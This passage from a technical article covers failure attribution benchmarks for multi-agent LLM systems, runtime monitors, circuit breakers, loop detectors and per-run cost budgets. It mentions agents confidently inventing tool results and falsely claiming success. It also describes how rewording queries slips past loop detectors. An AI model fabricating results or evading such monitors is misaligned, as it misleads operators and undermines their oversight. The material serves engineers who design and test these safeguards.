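The last row looks best, but its percentages appear to come from test sets of only 63 and 28 runs. If so, 39.3 per cent means 11 correct answers out of 28, which is compatible with a true rate from about 24 to 58 per cent. The two figures near 33 per cent are effectively tied. The best methods of 2026 therefore find the exact step in about half of the runs in the first group and a third or somewhat more of those in the second. A newer model doesn't necessarily help. Liao and colleagues got their figures with GPT-4o, from 2024, and their method did worse with the three newer open models they tried.

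Agent-level accuracy was higher, at 67 and 74 per cent for Liao and colleagues' method. That is accurate enough to suggest which component an engineer should inspect first, but not to let software rewrite that component's instructions unsupervised.

### Problems with the benchmarks

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed their 596 failed runs to look for the first database change after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 runs, or 11 per cent, contained such a change. In most of the others, the agent stopped while the task was still possible, and the label marked the point where it stopped. A rule that always picks the last step, without reading the run, was therefore right between 67 and 96 per cent of the time on three of their test sets. The share of failures with a verifiable decisive step varies greatly, and reached 87 per cent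 in one telecoms benchmark.

Other runs contain several errors. In the TRAIL benchmark, 81 per cent of the traces have more than one marked error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for several steps in a run to have caused the failure, which better reflects how engineers disagree in practice. A method may therefore score low on Who&When partly because some of its reasonable answers differ from the experts' choice.

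Planted errors avoid disputes over labels because the researcher knows exactly where each error was inserted. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, created by software that replays the start of a successful run exactly and then injects a failure. Jin and colleagues' network found the right step in 91 per cent of the text runs they tested, compared with 33 to 45 per cent on the original Who&When.

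Much of that difference may come from how the errors were planted. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-frequency classifier that processes each step's reasoning separately, without the rest of the run. It still found the faulty step in 95 to 100 per cent of runs from two of the benchmark's agent systems. In one of those systems, the injection process also left the steps after the planted error without written reasoning, so picking the last step with reasoning was right 99.7 per cent of the time. Models trained on these runs scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the later steps.

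In another benchmark, which mixes planted errors with natural ones, a word-frequency classifier found 65.7 per cent of the planted errors but only 20.0 per cent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the natural errors, finding 54.5 per cent of them and 48.1 per cent of the planted ones. The classifier's gap may partly reflect the kinds of task, since all the coding failures were planted and most of the tool-using failures were natural. Among tool-using tasks alone, its gap shrank to 12.5 points, which could be due to chance.

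### Why it failed

An engineer who has found the step still needs to know what kind of failure it was, because a stronger model won't fix a workflow that lacks verification. For systems with several agents, a common reference is MAST, a taxonomy Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, MAST sorts more than 1,600 traces into 14 failure modes, and coordination breakdowns and poor system design do as much harm as individual models' errors.

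Wang and colleagues group failures between agents in a similar way:

- Task specification: the goal, the constraints or an agent's role is unclear from the start.
- Orchestration: the plan omits a subtask, repeats one or assigns it to the wrong agent.
- Communication: agents exchange so many redundant messages that they lose track or run out of resources.
- Termination: the system stops too early, or keeps delegating work without end.

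They separate these from failures inside one agent, such as faulty reasoning, malformed tool calls and bad memory. The boundary is less clear in practice. If a team classifies the refund run by the tool agent's malformed call, which is only the symptom, it will attribute the failure to the wrong agent.

Within a single agent, reasoning seems to be the main weak point. *TRAJDEBUG* attributes 61 per cent of its customer-service failures and 57 per cent of its coding failures to reasoning errors, mainly misreadings of information the agent had gathered earlier in the run. The critical error often came in the middle of the run or later, so an engineer who reads only the first few steps will often miss it.

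A judge can also execute code, run tests and read error logs before it assigns blame for a failed software task, as the system described in *Verifying the Verifiers* does. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the system's best version reached 0.83, compared with 0.93 between human annotators. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's own mistakes to defects in the task. A company that relies on such a model could rewrite instructions that were fine.

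### The 96-run experiment

Wang and colleagues tested whether detection, attribution and repair work together. They wrote 32 small tasks in configuration management, order processing, incident recovery and data publication, and ran each three times, for a total of 96 runs. In 72 runs they altered one of the agent's decisions, so that it chose the wrong order, skipped the policy check or relied on outdated information. They left the other 24 unaltered. Every change to an order left a permanent audit record, so an agent could correct the order later but could not erase the record of having changed the wrong one.

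A run passed only if its final result was correct and the agent had done nothing unsafe on the way. The same 96 runs went through four settings, each of which added one function to the last:

| Setting | Passed | Correct result | Safe | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 8.00 |
| Repair after a failed run | 50.0% | 99.0% | 50.0% | 16.11 |
| Detection during the run | 85.4% | 97.9% | 87.5% | 12.48 |
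| Attribution as well | 87.5% | 100.0% | 87.5% | 11.24 |

Repair at the end fixed almost every result and doubled the number of steps, but all 48 unsafe runs stayed unsafe because the harmful action had already happened. Detection during the run cut the unsafe runs from 48 to 12 by interrupting the agent before the planted mistake led to further actions. In the other 12, the agent did something irreversible before the monitor's next check. More accurate detection can't help in those runs unless the check happens before the action.

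Attribution rescued only two more runs, a difference that could easily be chance, and saved about one step per run. The repair figures also depend on an evaluator that reported after each run whether the result was wrong. Live systems rarely have such an evaluator, and the expense agent's problem is that it lacks one.

The detector caught all 72 planted faults and raised no false alarms on the 24 clean runs. Three quarters of the runs in the experiment were faulty, which left too few clean runs to measure the false-alarm rate well. Even if the 24 clean runs were fully independent, a detector with a true false-alarm rate of almost 12 per cent could have produced the same result by luck. If 1 per cent of live runs were faulty, only about 8 per cent of that detector's alarms would be real, even if it still caught every fault.

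The faults may also have been unusually easy to spot. The system named the exact faulty step in all 72 runs, while the best methods do so in between a third and a half of cases on Who&When. Xu and Gao did not examine this experiment, but their results show how a planted error can leave clues that natural errors lack. Each planted fault also began with one wrong decision, whereas a run in which the agent gives up may have no such step.

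A company can only learn its own detection rate by having people check live runs, including runs that the detector did not flag. In the earlier example, where 1 per cent of runs are faulty and the detector catches 90 per cent of the faults, the 9,415 unflagged runs contain ten missed faults, so a reviewer would have to read about 940 unflagged runs to find one.

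## Circuit breakers and the detection of loops

In the 96-run experiment, Wang and colleagues prevented most of the unsafe actions by interrupting runs. Doing this on live traffic requires a mechanism that blocks the next call without waiting for a person. Engineers call this mechanism a circuit breaker, after the switch that cuts off an overloaded electrical circuit. Agent developers also use the name for simpler limits.

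### The original pattern

In ordinary software, a circuit breaker sits between a program and a service that the program depends on. It has three states:

- Closed: calls go through, and the breaker counts how many fail.
- Open: failures have reached a threshold, so the breaker returns an error immediately without contacting the service.
- Half-open: after a waiting period, the breaker lets a trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes, and if it fails, the breaker opens again.

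Manning's *Handling failure and latency* credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* with popularizing the circuit breaker pattern, though its exact origin is uncertain. The pattern is useful because a program that keeps waiting for a dead service ties up connections and memory that its other work needs. Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* notes that some errors are normal and shouldn't trip the breaker.

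Circuit breaker settings are harder to choose than they look, and *Napkin Problem 11*, a post that draws on experience at Shopify, tells readers that their breaker is "almost certainly configured wrong". In one of its examples, calls time out after five seconds, and the breaker opens after three failures and stays open for 15 seconds. A worker that makes one call at a time then wastes 15 seconds on failed calls for every 15 seconds that the breaker is open, so it loses about half its capacity.

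In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, Brooker (2022), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, raises a more basic objection. Brooker describes a database that keeps names from A to H on one machine, I to R on a second and S to Z on a third. A convention for people called Aaron overloads the first machine. If the breaker opens, Jane and Tracy lose access to machines that still work, and if it stays closed, it has no effect. Brooker argues that large systems are designed to keep working when one part fails, and that breakers "turn partial failures into complete failures". To avoid this, the caller would have to predict whether a particular call will succeed, which usually requires knowing how the service works inside.

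The objection applies to agents' tools too. If a refund API fails only for customers of one bank, a single breaker for the whole API stops everyone's refunds. A separate breaker for each bank fixes that, but each one handles fewer calls and takes longer to reach its threshold.

### Blocking a tool or halting a run

Agents can use circuit breakers in two ways. The first is a tool breaker, which blocks calls to a failing tool and works much like the original circuit breaker. All runs that use the tool should share one breaker, so that a hundred agents don't each discover the same outage.

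An agent reads the error from a blocked tool and chooses what to do next, so it may respond in ways that an ordinary program would not. When tools fail, some runs end with the agent confidently making up a result. The program around the agent should therefore record that the tool was unavailable and reject any claim that depends on the tool having worked, such as a claim that a refund went through.

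A run breaker stops a single run that is making no progress, even if every tool works. Kelly, in *AI Agent Circuit Breakers*, points out that breakers for ordinary services don't fully fit this case because a stuck agent keeps running and needs context to recover. Waiting 15 seconds may help an overloaded server, but not an agent that then receives the same prompt. The equivalent of a trial call is one more step with a change, such as a new instruction or a stronger model. Some run breakers, such as the per-run budgets in Microsoft's TokenOps, respond to spending instead of a lack of progress.

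Several older controls overlap with these two:

| Control | What sets it off | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | One call takes too long | Ends that call |
| Retry limit | One call keeps failing | Stops repeating that call |
| Rate limit | Too many calls in a period | Delays or refuses calls for a while |
| Step cap | The run reaches a fixed number of steps | Ends the run, even if it is doing well |
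| Tool breaker | Recent calls to a tool keep failing | Blocks the tool, then tries it again |
| Run breaker | Recent steps show no progress | Halts the run until something changes |

An agent that keeps successfully rereading the same file doesn't trigger a timeout or a retry limit. If it reads slowly enough, it won't reach a rate limit either. A person could stop it with a kill switch, but would first have to notice the loop.

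The controls can also work together. Brooker's *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022) reports that readers of his first post suggested a breaker that blocks only retries. This would weaken the objection about partial failures, since Jane's and Tracy's first attempts would still go through.

### Step caps

Most agent frameworks offer a step cap. In OpenAI's agent kit, the cap is `max_turns`, which defaults to 10 in the version Tessl documents, and a run that exceeds it stops with an error. In LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs of connected operations, the cap is `recursion_limit`, which defaults to 25 according to LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*. A gateway can also enforce a cap. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a limit on model calls per session, which works only if each call includes a session identifier.

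The setting can be available and still not cover the loop. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep making costly calls without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects. The most common kinds were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents (14). One of the loops was in an NVIDIA example assistant. If the model returned an empty reply, the program added the instruction "Respond with a real output" and called the model again, with no limit on attempts.

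Developers also put caps in the wrong place. Suppose a writing agent has a cap of ten steps, and an outer program sends its draft back until a reviewing agent approves it. Each new draft restarts the count, so the process can run forever without the writing agent exceeding its cap.

The 47 projects are 0.7 per cent of those scanned, which probably understates the risk because Hou and colleagues looked only for loops visible in the code and excluded agents that fail to make progress for semantic reasons. They also counted loops that could run forever, whether or not they did.

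tianpan.co's *Agent Circuit Breakers* (2026) argues that a step cap is a fuse and not a breaker, because it acts only after the agent has taken all the useless steps. Steps also differ greatly in cost, so a cap of fifty may be cheap for one agent and ruinous for another. And when a hard but legitimate task hits the cap, the team tends to raise it for every run. LangChain's troubleshooting page advises developers to check for a cycle or, if the graph is complex, to pass a higher limit, and its example is 1,000.

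This argument is stronger because the prompt grows with each step. At the growth rate in the introduction's example, fifty steps send about 1.5 million input tokens and a hundred send 5.5 million, so doubling the cap makes the worst case almost four times as expensive. A detector that recognised the loop after four steps would have stopped it at 26,000 tokens.

But a step cap also stops loops that nobody anticipated, because it doesn't depend on recognising them. It makes sense to keep the cap as a last resort, set above the length of nearly all successful runs, and to use a loop detector to stop the common cases earlier. tianpan.co also recommends keeping the cap.

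### How a loop detector works

A simple detector turns each tool call into a fingerprint, a short code that is the same whenever its inputs are the same, and looks for repeats:

```
history = the run's last 20 tool calls, from all its agents

after each tool call:
    entry = fingerprint of:
        tool name and normalised arguments
        result, without times and random identifiers
        outside state that the task should change
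    add entry to history

    if entry appears 4 times in history:
        trip("repeated call")
    if history ends with the same 2 or 3 entries, 3 times over:
        trip("cycle")

before each tool call:
    if tripped: hold the call back
```

Normalising the arguments means putting them into a standard form, so that an extra space or a different order of fields doesn't make two equal calls look different. tianpan.co recommends this because agents often vary their arguments in trivial ways. Results need normalising too, and *Tool-loop detection*, from the documentation for the agent program OpenClaw, describes removing details such as a command's duration and process number before comparing them.

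Comparing results as well as calls prevents many false trips. The coding agent OpenDev, described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), trips when the same tool name and arguments appear three times in the last 20 calls, regardless of the results. An agent that reruns the same tests after each edit to a file would therefore trip it on the third run, even if fewer tests failed each time. A formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is stricter and counts the second identical call within the window as a loop.

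The outside state might be the status of a refund or the contents of the files an agent is editing. Including it lets the detector detect a change the agent has made, even if the call and its result look the same. The team has to choose this state narrowly, because a fingerprint of the whole customer database would change whenever another customer placed an order, and the detector would never trip.

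Pseudocode in a forum thread titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro* includes a state version in the fingerprint for the same purpose. But if the version number rises with every change, the detector treats an edit by one agent and its reversal by another as progress. A fingerprint of the contents returns to its earlier value after the reversal, which exposes the cycle.

Developers disagree about how many repeats make a loop. The coding agent OpenHands has a lower threshold for repeated errors than for repeated successes, and *loop_detection.go*, from the coding agent Crush, looks only at the last ten steps:

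| Agent | What has to repeat | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDev (Bui) | Tool and arguments | 3 times in 20 calls |
| OpenHands | Action and result | 4 times |
| OpenHands | Action that ends in an error | 3 times |
| Crush (*loop_detection.go*) | Tool-call signature | More than 5 times in 10 steps |
| OpenClaw | Tool and arguments for a warning, result as well for a block | Warning at 10, block at 20 |

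The thresholds range from three to twenty, which suggests that developers set them by intuition. Systems also count repeated calls differently. OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many models, counts five identical calls in one step as a single attempt, because the model hasn't yet received a result that should have changed its next call. OpenDev counts each call separately, so three identical calls made at once could trigger its loop detection.

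### What happens after a trip

The mildest response to a loop is a corrective message telling the agent that it has made the same call several times with the same result and should try something else or report failure. *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs genetic sequencing pipelines with open models, reports results for a message that forces the model to write a summary instead of calling the tool again. The message fired 14 times across six sessions. It stopped the loop in 12 cases, and in the other two the agent continued until it reached the call cap.

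This is encouraging but far from precise. Several of the 14 cases came from the same session, and even if all of them were independent, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 60 to 96 per cent. *RADAgent* also includes a controlled test in which a simulated agent loops until it receives a message. Because the agent was programmed to stop when it receives the message, the test confirms that the mechanism works but not that real models respond to it.

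If the message fails, the program has to stop the calls itself. In OpenDev, the first trip adds a warning and skips the tool call. If the agent repeats the call, the program pauses and asks the user whether to allow it or break the loop. Bui includes the second stage because a model can ignore a warning but can't get past a halt in execution.

Another option is to change the model. OpenRouter can run the next step on a stronger model and then return to the cheaper one, with a limit on how often this happens in a conversation. OpenRouter also warns that if a call is blocked but the run is never stopped, the model can keep requesting that call forever. According to the forum thread on Gemini, repeated "duplicate call" errors can likewise become part of the loop.

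A system that halts an agent should save the work done so far. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer complains that runs that reach OpenAI's step cap end without returning the last tool result, although some of the work appears complete. tianpan.co suggests freezing the run and passing its partial work to a person, who can finish the customer's task. The case then becomes a test example for later versions. This works only if the breaker trips rarely enough for someone to read each case.

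### Four test cases

Suppose the tool agent in the refund run keeps sending the same fields and the API keeps returning status 400. The detector trips after the fourth rejection, and OpenHands' rule for errors would trip after the third. Both allow useless retries, since an identical request can't succeed, so the program could block the repeat after one rejection. A corrective message is risky here because an agent told that it needs a `refund_reason_code` may invent one, so a person should take over.

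The detector still checks each refund separately. The policy agent's new format affects every customer, so 10,000 refunds would produce 40,000 rejected calls before all the runs had tripped. An ordinary tool breaker might not count the 400 errors, since the API is healthy, or it might block all refunds, including those from agents that still use the old format. A breaker that counts this error separately for each version of the policy agent would open after a few customers' refunds failed and affect only the version at fault.

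Polling a slow job looks the same as being stuck. An agent that checks a 20-minute job every 30 seconds makes 40 identical calls and gets "still running" nearly every time. The detector above would stop it after two minutes. OpenRouter lets a developer exempt particular calls from the count, and the job can have a time limit instead. A better option is for the tool to wait until the job finishes and return one result, which also saves 39 model calls. If the tool reports how much of the job is complete, the detector can use that as a sign of progress. Elapsed time should not count, because it increases even when the job has frozen.

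An agent that rewords each attempt gets past the detector. It might search for "damaged goods policy", then "returns for broken items", then "defective product rules", and each query has a new fingerprint. OpenRouter says its detector doesn't catch changing inputs or rephrased text. OpenHands compares the agent's stated thought as well as its action, so a repeated action with a newly worded thought may also look new.

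Comparing only the results would help if all the searches returned the same documents. tianpan.co proposes two further signals. One is an unusual mix of tools, such as two hundred file reads in a run where three are normal. The other is a progress report that the agent has to write every few steps, giving its next subgoal and the remaining work. The same subgoal three times in a row suggests that the agent is stuck. But agents also make false claims of success, so a program should check the report against the outside state where it can.

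When two agents pass a task back and forth, separate loop detectors for each agent may miss it, because each agent keeps receiving new messages. A shared history of the whole run shows the alternation, but the wording of the messages probably changes each time. The detector can ignore the wording and count how often the same two agents hand the task over without any change in the outside state. A writer agent and an editor agent that exchange drafts would pass this test as long as the draft keeps changing, but they could go on polishing it forever, so they also need a cap on the number of exchanges.

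### Rules or judgement

Some developers doubt that counting can ever be enough to detect loops, because agents can reword the same request or polish their work endlessly. TinyFish argues that a failing server produces a clear signal, such as an error rate, but whether an agent is making progress is "a judgment call, not a measurement". Recognising that two agents are exchanging the same request in different words probably takes another model, because it requires understanding the words.

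The opposing view is that the stop has to be deterministic and outside the agent's control. Kelly, whose company sells such controls, argues that an agent can't talk its way past a limit enforced outside its own code. Fixed rules also let an engineer replay a run and get the same decision, as OpenRouter promises for its detector.

These positions are compatible because a model can decide that an agent is stuck and ordinary code can then stop it. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, uses rules to detect identical calls and a model to look for subtler loops. One revision delayed the model's first check from 30 to 40 turns, made later checks less frequent and added exceptions for work across many files, presumably to reduce false trips.

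Fixed rules are predictable, but they also misfire. In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user of the coding tool Cursor asked for an internet address in binary. The detector mistook the address's long run of zeros for a loop and cut off the answer.

As agents improve, they loop less often, so false trips become a larger share of all trips. OpenClaw leaves most of its loop detection off by default and says that flagship models rarely need it. According to a developer's notes in *Module loop_guard*, Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection and rely on the model. When loops are rare, most trips may be false, which is acceptable if a trip only adds one corrective message, but not if it discards an hour of work. If a model classifies an agent as stuck, the system should therefore send a message or ask a question, and halt the run only for clear repetition or a fixed cap.

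OpenClaw keeps one check on by default. When a conversation grows too long, the program compacts it into a shorter version. If the agent then makes the same call three times with identical results, the program aborts the run. This narrow rule makes sense even for strong models, since the shorter version may omit the failed attempts that would have warned the agent.

### The $47,000 and $437 loops

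Articles about runaway agents often cite two losses, one of $47,000 over eleven days and one of $437 overnight. Both stories come from people who were promoting a product to prevent such losses.

The $47,000 story goes back to a 2025 post about the start-up GetOnStack. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names the engineer as Teja Kusireddy, and ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) gives the fullest summary. Four agents researched market data, and two of them got stuck in a loop, one asking for help and the other for clarification. ZenML warns that the account is also a pitch for GetOnStack's platform.

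The reported costs for the four weeks were $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658, more than $21,000 short of the reported $47,000 total. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, by Data Party THU, repeats the first and last weekly figures and the total, but it retells the same story, so it doesn't confirm them.

The $437 story comes from *I Let My AI Agent Run Overnight. It Cost $437*, Magicrails' launch post for a software library that stops runaway agents. The post still has its marketing brief at the top, which says the library's documentation "sells the tool; this sells the problem". In the story, an agent had 1,200 legal documents to summarise but instead called `list_files("/data")` 14,000 times, until a token quota stopped it. The post shows no invoice or log. It also says each call used a few hundred tokens of context, although a list of 1,200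 file names would take well over a thousand.

Both stories changed as others retold them. Kelly describes the $437 agent's calls as "all failing", but in the original they all succeeded. Chedal, in *The Cost Circuit Breaker*, turns the two agents of the $47,000 story into one agent in a retry loop. A retry limit or an ordinary circuit breaker would have stopped the altered versions but not the originals. The remedies vary too. freeCodeCamp uses the $47,000 loop to introduce a "circuit breaker" that ends a loop when it exceeds hard limits, which is closer to a step cap.

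People did therefore publish these accounts, but whether the losses occurred as described is unconfirmed. The mechanisms are plausible, and Hou and colleagues found code that would allow both kinds of loop. InfoQ (2026) covers better-documented cases of runaway spending, including one from May 2026 that the network engineer Lan Tian described in detail. It also reports that cloud billing alerts arrive about a day after the money is spent, so an alert could have cut short an eleven-day loop but would have come too late for an overnight one.

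## Cost ceilings on a single run

A cost ceiling blocks further spending once the total reaches a set limit, so it can stop an agent stuck in a loop overnight, which a billing alert would report too late. A run budget is a cost ceiling shared by all the agents in one run. The right limit depends on what runs normally cost.

### What a run costs

Providers charge one price for input tokens (the prompt) and a higher one for output tokens (the reply). The cost of a run is therefore:

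```
sum over all calls of
    input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price
```

Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of 4,000 tokens, and every step adds 1,500, of which 500 are model output and the rest tool results. Input costs $5 per million tokens and output $25, the prices for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's *Pricing*. The first step costs about 3 cents. The 200th sends a prompt of 302,500 tokens and costs about $1.53, though the agent may do no more work in it than in the first. For n steps, the total is:

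```
$5/million × (4,000n + 1,500 × n(n − 1)/2) + $25/million × 500n
```

Each step resends the earlier steps, which adds the term n(n − 1)/2 and makes the cost grow roughly with the square of the number of steps. Ten steps cost about $0.66 and 200 steps cost about $156, so 20 times as many steps cost 235 times as much.

Microsoft splits the number of calls into the loop's depth (steps in sequence) and its breadth (sub-agents in parallel). At these prices, depth costs more. One agent taking 50 steps costs $10.81, while five sub-agents each taking ten steps from a fresh prompt cost $3.31 in total. The real saving is probably smaller, since sub-agents often have to read the same material.

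The formula leaves out some charges, such as the $10 Anthropic bills per 1,000 web searches. More importantly, it leaves out whatever the agent does with the company's money, so a refund agent with a run budget of $2 can still pay 1,299 to the wrong customer.

### What caching and shorter prompts change

For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store new text in its cache for five minutes, and a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. If the agent never pauses long enough for the stored text to expire, the example changes as follows:

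| Steps | Input tokens sent | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107,500 | $0.66 | $0.28 |
| 50 | 2,037,500 | $10.81 | $2.09 |
| 200 | 30,650,000 | $155.75 | $19.56 |

Caching cuts the cost of the long run by seven eighths, but the agent still resends everything at each step, so a run with twenty times as many steps costs 70 times as much. A pause can also reduce the saving. If the agent waits ten minutes for approval before step 200, the provider has to store the whole prompt again, and that step costs $1.90 instead of $0.17.

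Shortening the context reduces the amount of repeated text. If the program cuts the prompt back to 4,000 tokens after every 20 steps, 200 steps cost about $21 without caching and $6 with it, plus the cost of writing the summaries. However, shortening can interfere with caching, because OpenAI warns that summarising or truncating earlier messages can reset the cache. A 34,000-token prompt costs about 2 cents to reuse from the cache and 21 cents to store again. Trimming a little at every step could therefore cost more over 200 steps than never trimming, so it is better to make large, infrequent cuts.

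Studies disagree about which tokens contribute most to cost. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that reused input was the largest cost in every phase of coding runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) found that output made up 2.7 per cent of the tokens but 51 per cent of the cost in 2,700 coding runs with Kimi K3. Smékal concludes that taking fewer steps saves more than trimming the prompt, but notes that the split between input and output costs depends on prices and on how often input is read from the cache.

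The difference may be partly due to the length of the runs. With caching, output accounts for 45 per cent of the cost of the ten-step run above but only 13 per cent of the cost of the 200-step run. Trimming the prompt therefore saves a smaller share of the cost on short runs than on the long ones that budgets are meant to stop.

### Alerts, monthly caps, gateway limits and run budgets

Several controls have names that suggest they limit spending, but they count different things:

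| Control | What it counts | What happens at the limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Spending on an account or project | Somebody gets a message | Everything, until that person acts |
| Monthly cap on a key | All calls that use one key in a month | Further calls with that key fail | One run that uses up the month's money |
| Gateway request limit | The size, model or rate of requests | The gateway refuses, delays or reroutes a request | Hundreds of acceptable requests that add up |
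| Run budget | All calls in one run | That run stops or changes course | Waste that stays below the budget |

A spending cap can stop a runaway agent in the middle of a run if it counts spending as calls finish. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* describes budgets that do this for each key, the credential a program uses to identify itself to a provider or gateway. The gateway can refuse the next call once the budget is spent. Microsoft argues that a monthly cap can't stop a runaway agent because the total is known only after the fact, but this is true only of caps that rely on the bill.

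A monthly cap is too large to limit a single run, and reaching it stops every agent that shares the key. With a cap of $1,000, the agent in the example could take about 510 steps without caching before its key stopped working. LiteLLM can combine budget windows, such as $10 a day and $100 a month, which limits the loss to one day's budget but still blocks the other agents for the rest of that day.

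### How large to make the budget

The cost of a run is hard to predict. Bai and colleagues gave 500 coding tasks to eight models, four times each. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. Human judgements of difficulty helped only a little in predicting cost. About 7 per cent of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour.

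Asking the agent to estimate its usage doesn't work well either. In the same study, the correlation between predicted and actual usage was at most 0.39 (where 1 is perfect), and all the models underestimated, so a budget based on the agent's estimate would usually be too small.

A trial run is more informative. Smékal ran a new task once in a cheap setting, for 11 cents, and used the pattern of costs on four other tasks to predict the new task's cost with other instructions and levels of model reasoning. The typical error was 36 per cent, compared with 161 per cent without the trial. Smékal had to multiply the prediction by 1.9 to cover the average cost in 90 per cent of settings, and ten trial runs lowered this only to 1.7. Single runs also vary around their average, so a budget needs a further margin. Smékal tested only five tasks and one model, so the multiplier may well differ for other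 tasks and models. A team that already has traces can skip the prediction and set the budget above the cost of nearly all its successful runs.

A ceiling at that level probably sacrifices few correct results. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents viewed and edited the same files more often, which suggests that much of the extra spending produced no progress.

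### The check before each call

The simplest run budget adds up the cost of finished calls and refuses the next one once the total reaches the limit, so the call that exceeds the limit always goes through. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes such a budget for agents that run on the company's servers. A session capped at 50 cents may stop at 53, and the overshoot can be as large as one request per parallel thread. The sample message in Docker's documentation likewise shows $0.0312 spent out of $0.0300. Anthropic pauses the session until somebody raises or removes the cap, while a budget stop in Docker is final.

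An overshoot of a few cents rarely matters, but a late call in a long run can cost over a dollar, and twenty parallel threads could each make such a call. A stricter check compares the most the next call could cost with the money left.

Suppose a run has $0.30 left, and the agent's next call has 30,000 input tokens and an output limit of 8,000 tokens. At the same prices as before, the input costs $0.15 and the output could cost up to $0.20, for a total of $0.35. The input leaves $0.15 for output, so the program lowers the output limit to 6,000 tokens and sends the call. If the input alone cost more than $0.30, the program would block the call.

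Caching raises the worst-case cost of a call. If most of the prompt is in the cache, the input costs about $0.02, but if the cached text has just expired, the provider charges the higher price for storing it again and the input costs almost $0.19. To enforce a firm ceiling, a program has to assume the cache has expired and allow only 4,500 output tokens. It also needs to stop when the output allowance falls below a set minimum, because a reply cut off in the middle of a tool call is useless and the provider still charges for it.

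The check is only as accurate as its estimate. The library in *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) estimates the input from the length of the request and adds a safety margin. By default, it set aside four to six times what the calls cost. Counting the tokens exactly brought the amount set aside close to the real cost but delayed each call by one to two seconds. Khan also warns that, for some reasoning models, providers bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover, so a team should check what its provider's limit includes.

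In Khan's main test, five other methods each exceeded a two-cent cap in all 30 runs, while the new library never did. The five included step caps, which don't track spending, and checks that run after a call finishes. But the test counted any overshoot as a failure, however small.

### Agents that share a budget

Parallel agents can overspend even if each one checks the remaining budget before each call. Suppose a run has $0.30 left and two agents are each about to make a call that could cost $0.20. If both check the budget at the same moment, both calls go ahead, and together they may cost $0.40.

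The solution is a shared ledger in which each agent reserves its worst case before it calls:

1. The first agent reserves $0.20, which leaves $0.10.
2. The second agent asks for $0.20 and has to wait or make a smaller call.
3. The first call finishes and turns out to have cost $0.08.
4. The ledger replaces the reservation with the real cost, which leaves $0.22.
5. The second agent can now reserve its $0.20.

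The ledger has to check the balance and record the reservation as a single operation. If another agent can read the balance between those two steps, the original problem returns.

Khan tested whether three agents running at once would exceed a shared cost cap. The cap was 60 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), and each call cost 23. Without a lock on the shared counter, all three calls went through in all 30 trials, spending 69 units each time. With a lock and reservations, none of the 30 trials exceeded the cap. The trials were nearly identical by design, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice.

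The safe version also did less work. Each agent reserved 31 units, so only one fitted under the cap, although two calls together would have cost only 46. Cautious reservations can leave much of a budget unused, at least until earlier calls finish. Dividing the budget among the agents in advance also prevents overspending, but one agent may then run out while another has budget left.

Khan collected 110 entries from the public issue trackers of agent projects. Of these, 63 are confirmed overruns, and 11 of the 110 involve agents that delegate work to other agents. The largest loss was about $2,150 for one user. These cases are better documented than the $47,000 story, but they don't show how common cost problems are, because Khan searched for them.

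Reservations need rules for calls that go wrong. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, releases the reservation if a call definitely never started. If the call was sent but its usage can't be determined, the system charges the maximum. This protects the ceiling but can make a run look more expensive than it was. In LiteLLM, which also reserves money by default, reservations that are never settled can cause new requests to be refused after the original ones have finished. Users can switch reservations off as a temporary remedy, but parallel requests may then exceed the budget.

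### How TokenOps works

TokenOps, an open-source system that Microsoft described in 2026, combines most of these ideas. It gives every run an identifier that agents pass along with the work. A wrapper around the model and the tools records each call in a ledger under that identifier, along with the agent and the step, so a team can see what each part of a run cost. Before each call, the wrapper compares the run's spending with the budget and applies the policies.

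A policy can steer the run, which means changing the next call, or halt it, which means refusing all further calls until an operator resumes the run. Steering comes first because halting a legitimate run does harm of its own. The policies are fixed rules and no model takes part in enforcing them. The main ones are:

| Policy | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| `cost_guard` | Spending passes about 80% of the budget | Switch to a cheaper model and trim the prompt, once per run |
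| `pre_call_worst_case` | The next call might not fit | Lower its output limit or halt |
| `cost_budget` | Spending reaches the budget | Halt |
| `step_cap` | The run makes too many calls | Halt |
| `concurrency_cap` | Too many calls are in progress at once | Queue or refuse |
| `tool_output_cap` | A tool returns too much text | Store the text and give the agent a reference |

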